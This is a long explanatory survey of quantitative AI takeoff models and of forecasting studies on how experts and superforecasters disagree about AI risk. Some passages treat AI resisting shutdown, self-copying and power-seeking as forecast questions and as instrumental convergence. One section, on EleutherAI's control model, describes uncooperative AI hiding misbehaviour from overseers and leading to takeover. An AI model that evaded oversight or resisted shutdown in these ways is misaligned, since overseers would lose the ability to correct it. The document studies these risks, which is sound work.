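Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and the speed-up is about 9.2. Even infinitely fast AI could only raise the speed-up to 10. If AI could do 99 hours of the work instead of 90, the speed-up would be about 50. People who expect an explosion and people who expect Amdahl's law to hold can therefore use the same formula and disagree about whether p, the share of the work AI can do, will keep rising towards 1.

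People with rival views may not agree on the equation, though. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) uses a *Cobb–Douglas* formula, which raises the factor by which coding output grows to the power of the share of time that researchers spend coding. If they spend half their time on code and produce eight times as much of it, their research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's formula gives 1.8. Cobb–Douglas lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of everything else, so output has no upper limit, whereas in this example Amdahl's formula never lets it more than double. Choosing between the formulas therefore means taking a side on whether bottlenecks can prevent an explosion.

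Bottlenecks can also exist within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If each step takes 50 units of resources and AI cuts one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 to 50.5. Progress looks explosive for a while, then stalls. They call this a growth spurt and think it is likely, because AI will probably help most with tasks whose results are easy to check.

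The expanding pie is harder to model, because p in Amdahl's formula is a share of a fixed list of tasks. If AI automates all of today's 100 hours, the formula has no bottleneck left. But in an expanding pie, the next improvement then depends on ten hours of work that nobody used to do, such as working out what a thousand AI agents have done. A model would need a rule for how quickly such tasks appear, how much they matter and how soon AI learns to do them. If AI learns them faster than they appear, the result is still an explosion. Nobody has data on tasks that don't exist yet, so modellers could choose a rule that gives whatever result they expected.

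| Dynamic | Setting | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | p rises to 1, and λ is greater than β | Eventually nothing |
| Fizzle | p rises to 1, but λ is less than β or capability has a ceiling | Less and less, while progress slows |
| Amdahl's law | p stays below 1 | The remaining tasks, which set the pace |
| Expanding pie | The list of tasks keeps growing | New tasks, as AI takes over old ones |

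One model can represent the first three dynamics if its users accept a common formula for bottlenecks, but the fourth requires a different kind of model.

### Davidson's model and GATE

The first detailed takeoff models started from the human brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system as capable as a brain. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, a later model by the research organisation Epoch AI, added AI R&D automation to this approach. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes both models in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced its own model.

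Both models use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. They divide AI research into many tasks. The user enters how much effective compute it would take to automate all of them, and how much less it would take to automate 20 per cent. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks. A growth equation like the one above gives the rate at which this AI labour and the computing power for experiments improve the software. Better software raises effective compute, which allows AI to take over still more tasks.

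With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. The AI Futures Project also notes that neither team claims to have a good model of what happens after AI research is fully automated, which is what people who disagree about takeoff need most from a model.

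Some rival views fit easily. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can enter a small gap between 20 per cent and full automation, and someone who expects a gradual one can enter a large gap. A sceptic who thinks present methods have fundamental limits could get a suitably late date by entering an enormous requirement for effective compute. But the delay in the model would then come from a shortage of computing power, when the sceptic thinks more computing power won't help. If developers built far more data centres than expected, the model's date for AGI would move earlier, even though the sceptic would see no reason to expect AGI sooner.

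### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model uses METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, instead of the comparison with the brain. The first of its three stages extends METR's trend until AI can do all of a leading company's coding, a milestone called the *automated coder*. The calculation accounts for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers.

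The second stage covers *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from results. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can run AI research alone. The third stage continues to superintelligence. Users can change the settings on a website, and the team runs many simulations with randomly drawn values.

The last stage depends on two opposing effects, much like those of λ and β. AI systems with better taste get more out of each experiment, but further improvements take more and more research effort. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the second effect is stronger. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. But in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where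 each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Takeoff can be fairly quick even without this acceleration from taste, because the company keeps buying more chips.

Changing the model altered the forecast more than new evidence did. With median settings, one version of the *AI 2027* timelines model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031. The team attributes about two of these five years to a smaller benefit from early automation, and about one year each to new estimates for the settings, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power needed for experiments.

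Some of this corrected mistakes in the older model, which had a bug in how it calculated the benefit of automation between the present and the superhuman coder. The older model also assumed, without the team realising, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This amounts to setting β to zero in the growth equation. People could have argued about the model's inputs for a long time without examining this important assumption.

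When the people who built the new model entered their own beliefs, its results still differed from their forecasts. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. He also raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition favoured an earlier date, but he mostly deferred to the model, keeping its median and widening the range around it.

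These adjustments are sensible, but they weaken the claim that a model makes reasoning explicit, because a reader can check the simulation's route to late 2030 much more easily than the reasons for adding a year and a half for model error.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update from the project shortened the timelines slightly and reported that better modelling and evidence had made the team somewhat more confident.

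People with opposing views can enter a wide range of beliefs about laboratories. They can choose whether METR's trend accelerates, continues at its present rate or slows down. With Kokotajlo's other settings, replacing an accelerating trend with a steady exponential one delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Someone who doubts that AI can acquire research taste can make that taste improve more slowly and get a fizzle.

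Narayanan and Kapoor would find few settings to adjust in this model. It mainly estimates how far AI can automate and speed up AI research, and the team calculates general abilities only very roughly from that. It has no variables for hospitals adopting AI, regulators intervening or governments racing each other, although political choices decide how *AI 2027* ends. So both sides could accept the same trajectory from the model and still disagree about the world in 2035.

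### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding staff and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. They avoid giving "recursive self-improvement" a technical meaning because some people use it for any contribution by AI to its own development and others only for full automation.

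Their main model separates steps that the growth equation combines. Better algorithms raise capabilities, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. To find the strength of the loop, they multiply three factors:

return to research × extra research effort from capability × extra capability from better algorithms.

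If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself. The return to research equals λ divided by β. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at 1, which is exactly the threshold between explosive progress and progress that fizzles out.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and put the third factor at 6.5. The middle factor must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

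The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between the release of Anthropic's coding tool in February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, but that the gain per point has been rising. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but might be soon.

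This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. One estimate they cite is that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, that lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. Another estimate, for the main stage of training at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold a year, which raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. Research inputs may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

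In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They also don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Of the models here, this one comes closest to including the economic sceptic's view. It can separate *narrow* capabilities, which improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce economic value. AI might become excellent at speeding up training while remaining poor at work for which developers have little data. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate, but economic growth would not. Another version adds a slower loop, in which AI raises income that pays for more chips and data. This version could produce an acceleration even when the software loop is too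 weak to produce one alone.

The sceptic has some evidence that capability is only weakly linked to output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. But the model uses a single elasticity to represent every step between the release of a product and, for example, the reorganisation of a hospital around it. Narayanan and Kapoor could set that elasticity low and get slow growth, though the model would still leave out the feedback from users to developers that they describe.

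The equations do not include politics, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss separately. They note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Two people could agree on every elasticity and still reach different forecasts if only one of them expects such opposition to spread.

### A model of whether people keep control

A faster trajectory matters more if people lose control along the way. In August 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of whether they will. It takes the growth of AI labour as given and measures progress by the amount of AI labour rather than by date, so people who disagree about when takeoff will happen can use the same model of control.

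The model divides AI work on building new AI into two pools. *Cooperative* work helps people oversee and correct future systems. *Uncooperative* work makes future systems harder to oversee, and tends to produce successors that do the same. Some cooperative work accidentally creates uncooperative systems, an effect EleutherAI calls *leakage*. Developers and cooperative AI find and fix some misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI gets better at hiding it.

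A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these rates interact. It assumes that both pools reproduce equally well, that 6 per cent of cooperative work leaks into the uncooperative pool, and that developers fix a constant share of all uncooperative work, making it cooperative. If they fix nothing, the uncooperative share eventually reaches 100 per cent, because no work returns to the cooperative pool. The share settles at 35 per cent if they fix 10 per cent, at 19 per cent if they fix 20 per cent, and at 8 per cent if they fix 40 per cent. In the full model, the share that developers fix can change over time, since new systems keep creating new ways to fail.

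In EleutherAI's central settings, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. The team treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk. Halving the leakage, increasing monitoring about threefold, or fixing known problems six times as fast would each keep the share just below 10 per cent. Slightly more pessimistic settings lead to a complete takeover.

The result also depends on the team's assumption that AI systems will pass on every observed case of misbehaviour to their successors, which the team concedes isn't true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads this way, the uncooperative share ends at around 1.5 per cent. This assumption matters more than most of the policies the model could test.

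EleutherAI also tried to reproduce *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one generation of AI is fairly honest and the next plots against its makers. The model keeps leakage constant, so the team had to raise it to 90 per cent by hand when the dangerous system appears. The team could then reproduce a takeover, and found that the jump in leakage would noticeably increase observed misbehaviour. To keep the uncooperative share to just over 10 per cent after that, developers would need to become about 30 times better at both monitoring and fixing. The team considers this roughly consistent with the scenario's slowdown ending, but the model cannot represent the alignment breakthrough on which that ending relies. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*.

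Someone who expects people to keep control could enter a low leakage value and get a safe result. As with the earlier models, that value may not capture why they expect people to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to notice problems and respond, but the model keeps safety policy fixed from the start, even as observed misbehaviour rises. EleutherAI lists this among the model's limitations and warns that the model becomes unreliable once the uncooperative share is large.

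People on both sides could track observed misbehaviour. Across EleutherAI's simulations, 35 per cent end well. The share is 60 per cent among those where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour catches up with human labour, and 29 per cent among the rest. Observed misbehaviour would be a useful warning, but low levels would not guarantee a good outcome, because every safe trajectory in the simulations has an unsafe one that looks almost identical.

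### What evidence could fix the settings

The most disputed setting is how much AI speeds up AI research, and most of the evidence comes from people's own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold figure from Anthropic. Doubling productivity over the same 16 points would mean a gain of only about 4 per cent per point.

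Experiments would be better, but they have become harder to run. In METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced developers 20 per cent slower. METR began a larger trial that August but judged the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would tend to understate AI's benefits.

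Another approach is to measure discoveries directly. The Decoder describes a METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each 1 per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on a version that people had already optimised. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. These results suggest that gains become scarce once people have found the easy ones, but a small public project may be a poor guide to research at a large company.

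There is even less evidence on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, which determines whether Amdahl's formula or Cobb–Douglas is more accurate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from price changes, but their results were inconclusive.

Better data may not settle the choice of model either. Toner and colleagues found that each side has assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence, and Kokotajlo thinks that working out how to model takeoff properly currently matters more than evidence about particular settings. Opponents therefore have reason to examine the equations before they compare inputs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers try to break the core assumptions of influential takeoff models, test how sensitive the results are, and check old predictions against events. The AI Futures Project found its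 own error about diminishing returns only after the forecast became famous.

Some useful tests would be easy to run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, their answers would support people who expect bottlenecks. If they said it would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, an explosion driven by AI labour would be easier to believe.

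## Studies in which opponents forecast together

People who can't agree on a model's settings can still work out how much they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has had opponents do this together. Its main such study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which each side has to describe the other's position fairly and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

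The study followed an earlier attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters* (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) forecast threats to humanity, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

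Readers of the results suggested several reasons. The superforecasters might have been new to the arguments, the experts might not have been the right people to make the case, and discussion had declined during the tournament. The institute designed the new study partly to test these explanations.

### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of the collaboration, which ran in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. The institute recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasons well. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom it expected to put the risk above 10 per cent, from among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers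 who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of this second group.

Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

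The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
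| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so there is little sign that they moved towards the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

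The strict definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap, but not most of it. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were 1 per cent and 32 per cent, so the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched, which suggests that the gap was not due to a failure to engage with each other's arguments. Both groups said the sceptics' case was that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the theory of AI risk has little direct evidence behind it. Both said the concerned group's case included rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless, and *instrumental convergence*,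 the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off because doing so helps with almost any goal.

A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' description of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. Missing this argument would be serious, because it reflects the same disagreement over framing that arose over Carlsmith's six steps. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making it, and the sceptics may not have heard it often.

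Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though some people on each side still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues consider all this moderate evidence that poor engagement was not the main cause of the dispute. They allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarise an argument.

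Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also often leave people's beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers, for example that the work had shown when each side's intuition held.

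### Measuring the value of a question

If the groups understood each other, perhaps they disagreed about what would happen in the next few years. To test this, the institute used two measures of how much a near-term question mattered to someone's long-term forecast.

*Value of information* is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change one person's forecast. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that might be a crux. The forecaster gives probabilities for U, for C, and for U if C happens. The probability of U if C does *not* happen then follows:

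P(U given not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)) / (1 − P(C)).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28 per cent. If it doesn't, her forecast should fall to 15.7 per cent under the formula.

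The next step is to measure the size of each change. For a move from an old probability p to a new probability q, the measure is

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

using logarithms to base 10. The institute uses a logarithmic measure because it considers a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent more significant, in many cases, than one from 15 to 18 per cent. Alice's rise to 28 per cent has a D of 0.00797 and her fall to 15.7 per cent has a D of 0.00266. Weighting these by her probabilities gives the value of information:

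0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045.

This number means little by itself, so the institute compares it with the value of the best possible question, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who thinks the catastrophe is 20 per cent likely, that answer would be worth 0.217. Alice's crux is therefore worth about 2 per cent of the maximum, which was a fairly good score in this study.

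*Value of discrimination* is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The best question on this measure was a version of Alice's: whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

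| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the institute combines their chances with the logarithmic pool, which gives 22.2 per cent. The expected gap is then

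0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

or about one point less than today. The institute's own measure of the gap is logarithmic too. It is based on how much each person's score would improve if they switched to the other's forecast and the other turned out to be right. On that scale, the gap shrinks by 5.35 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 percentage points, slightly more than the simple average gives.

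Yael doesn't expect to move towards Blake. Her two possible future forecasts, weighted by her own 31.5 per cent chance of a "yes", average 22.9 per cent, which is her current forecast. The expected gap shrinks only because it is calculated with the pooled chance of a "yes", which is lower than hers and so gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure her. Almost all of any narrowing would come from Yael, since Blake's forecast barely changes with either answer.

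### What near-term events would change

The participants and the institute proposed about 250 cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. It then asked for more careful forecasts on four of them. The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. Each median can come from a different person, so the rows do not fit the formula exactly.

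| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
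| Major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 23.8% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year or more on average | 10% | 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |

Even the best of these questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The METR question was the best or joint best of the set, and in one of its two versions was the top question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. Another question that would help a little was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both sides would take such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself.

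Arithmetic partly explains this result. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't coherently give more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. People who disagree this strongly have also, in effect, discounted most of the evidence they expect to see. The institute did not ask how forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together, which might have a much larger effect.

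The groups also differed on which questions mattered most. Four of the concerned group's top five were about alignment: researchers' opinions, a possible solution, and two versions of the METR question. The sceptics cared more about whether technologies that could kill everyone were on the way, and whether AI systems had sought power or swung an election. Both groups gave alignment a 5 per cent chance of being solved. A solution would cut the concerned group's risk estimate to 2 per cent and leave the sceptics' unchanged, so the groups agree on how likely a solution is but not on how it would affect the risk.

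The top crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think social pressure is a less likely explanation than a reasonable inference that trusted peers would change their minds only after learning something important. Both explanations fit the answers. Either way, the crux is of little use to a funder, because it doesn't identify what would persuade those peers.

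The answers to some questions would widen the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. The strongest example was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Pooling the two groups' medians gives about an 8 per cent chance that they would, so the likely answer is "no". That answer would raise the concerned group's median to 32 per cent and have no effect on the sceptics.

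Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. These included economic growth, a US law requiring tests before deployment, and whether AI would produce published review articles and hit apps. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and some noted that the American economy had grown by 4 per cent a year in the late 1990s without AI. Experts and officials may have good reason to argue about such indicators, but they aren't what divides these two groups on existential risk.

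### Agreement about the very long term

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within a thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

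This comparison changes both the length of time and the kinds of harm, so it can't show how much each contributes. But other answers suggest that timing matters a great deal. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Participants also estimated the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

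The sceptics thought centuries could pass between AI outthinking people and AI running the world. Some of them argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still need humans. This resembles the diffusion crux, but concerns political power rather than economic change. The institute has only a preliminary explanation of the gap and lists it as a subject for further research.

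The groups also differed in three other long-term expectations: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to danger. All three are hard to turn into questions that resolve by 2030, which helps explain why the near-term cruxes did so badly.

Forecasts over centuries deserve little confidence. Most evidence about the accuracy of this kind of forecasting comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and many participants stressed their uncertainty. Yet the numbers may matter less for policy than for the debate. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought policy should be the same whether AI had a 1 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of killing 60 per cent of humanity.

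### Worldviews and motives

The last explanation the institute considered was that the groups differ about more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals disappeared. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

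Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed how to interpret this. One pointed out that trust in theory counts as a worldview only if the concerned group applies it to other subjects too. If they make an exception for AI, it looks more like special pleading. The institute hasn't tested whether they do, though it proposes to.

Another commenter thought the reliance on theory might follow from the position itself. Sceptics can appeal to history, in which nothing like this has happened, but anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument with several steps to explain why the future will be different.

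A third commenter accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter saw the failure to convince people chosen for their forecasting record as strong evidence against the argument, and also suspected *motivated reasoning*, in which people accept a conclusion because they want it to be true. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

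Superforecasters also have something at stake, because they made their reputations partly by relying on how often similar things have happened before, a method the concerned group considers unsuitable for AI. Every concerned participant who changed a forecast during the project lowered it, which isn't what one would expect from people protecting a flattering belief. The study can't show whose motives had more influence, but Rosenberg and colleagues take seriously the possibility that something other than evidence keeps the groups from agreeing.

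### Asking experts to build conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method for reliably finding good cruxes, which may be rare. They reported the results in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A *conditional tree* is a simple Bayesian network made of events that would make some final outcome more or less likely. The outcome in this study was human extinction because of AI by 2100, which they defined as AI reducing the population to below 5,000.

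The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After a ten-minute introduction to the method, each person estimated the risk of extinction. They then suggested an event that might happen by a certain date, such as 2030, and would change that estimate a lot. The event had to have at least a 10 per cent chance, given the earlier events on the tree. They gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, then added another event at a later date, such as 2050, and so on. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

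The institute's staff turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each so that the institute could discard the weaker ones. They then spent around 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions. Eleven concerned experts answered a random selection. The table gives the average value of information for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

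| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the response does not reduce the danger (by 2050) | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap (by 2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
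| Investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention (by 2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters again gave more weight to visible harm, while the experts gave more weight to alignment. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular questions from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the best of which scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions resolving by 2030, questions from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could have been due to chance.

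That comparison gives the trees an advantage, because the institute had filtered most of its own questions for their value but chose the platforms' questions for their popularity. Platforms also publish questions that interest people for reasons unrelated to extinction. The result shows that a deliberate search can find more valuable questions than the popular ones, but not that the interviews were essential to that search.

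The rankings are also fragile, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' top question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, averaged 3.6 per cent across eight superforecasters, but would have averaged about 0.5 per cent without one person's score of 25 per cent. That person thought the event had only a 0.5 per cent chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The filter worked badly for the experts, because colleagues had stood in for them at that stage. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the institute had picked at random from the low scorers, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

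### What conditional forecasts show about a person's model

Conditional forecasts that don't identify a strong crux can still show how someone's beliefs fit together. Many different models of the world could lead to the same estimate of risk. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a tree of conditional forecasts shows the probabilities behind the estimate.

On average, learning that no aligned AGI existed by 2070 would multiply the experts' estimates of extinction risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that there was probably no AGI at all, while the experts apparently thought a dangerous one more likely. The two groups respond in opposite directions because they make different assumptions about capabilities, which their overall estimates would not reveal.

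Asking about combinations of events shows more than asking about each event separately. Seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four high-scoring events, and the risk of extinction in each. Their average estimate of that risk would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four bad events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. This exercise is close to filling in the tables of a Bayesian network.

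The exercise may also have changed people's minds. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster raised an estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and another from 1 to 4.2 per cent. Each participant could see the overall risk that their answers implied, which might have led these two to reconsider. News about AI in between might also explain the change.

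However, conditional forecasts don't show what a person thinks *causes* what. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations. Someone could believe that the regulations would reduce risk, but also that governments would pass them only after something alarming had happened. This person's estimate of risk would then be higher if the regulations passed. Most participants seem to have answered this way, considering everything they would infer from an event. An official deciding whether to regulate instead needs a forecast of what would happen if the law passed and everything else stayed the same.

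People can also imagine different events when they read the same words. James, a sceptic in the report, thought a positive finding from METR might mean that AI barely had the three abilities and had never used them outside a test. A concerned participant is more likely to picture an AI resisting a government's attempts to turn it off. Each side can therefore accept a surprising result without changing its view, much as participants in the CSET workshop could explain away ambiguous evidence.

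### How participants and questions affected the results

The collaboration had eleven people on each side, too few to show how common either view is. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so recruitment partly explains the size of the gap between them. It also chose the sceptics from people whose forecasts were still below 1 per cent in a tournament designed to persuade them. A group with less settled views might have moved more.

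The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts or researchers. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their own study has the same problem and can't separate the effects of forecasting skill, professional training and prior opinion. A better design would include concerned superforecasters and sceptical AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor's view might have had more support in such a group.

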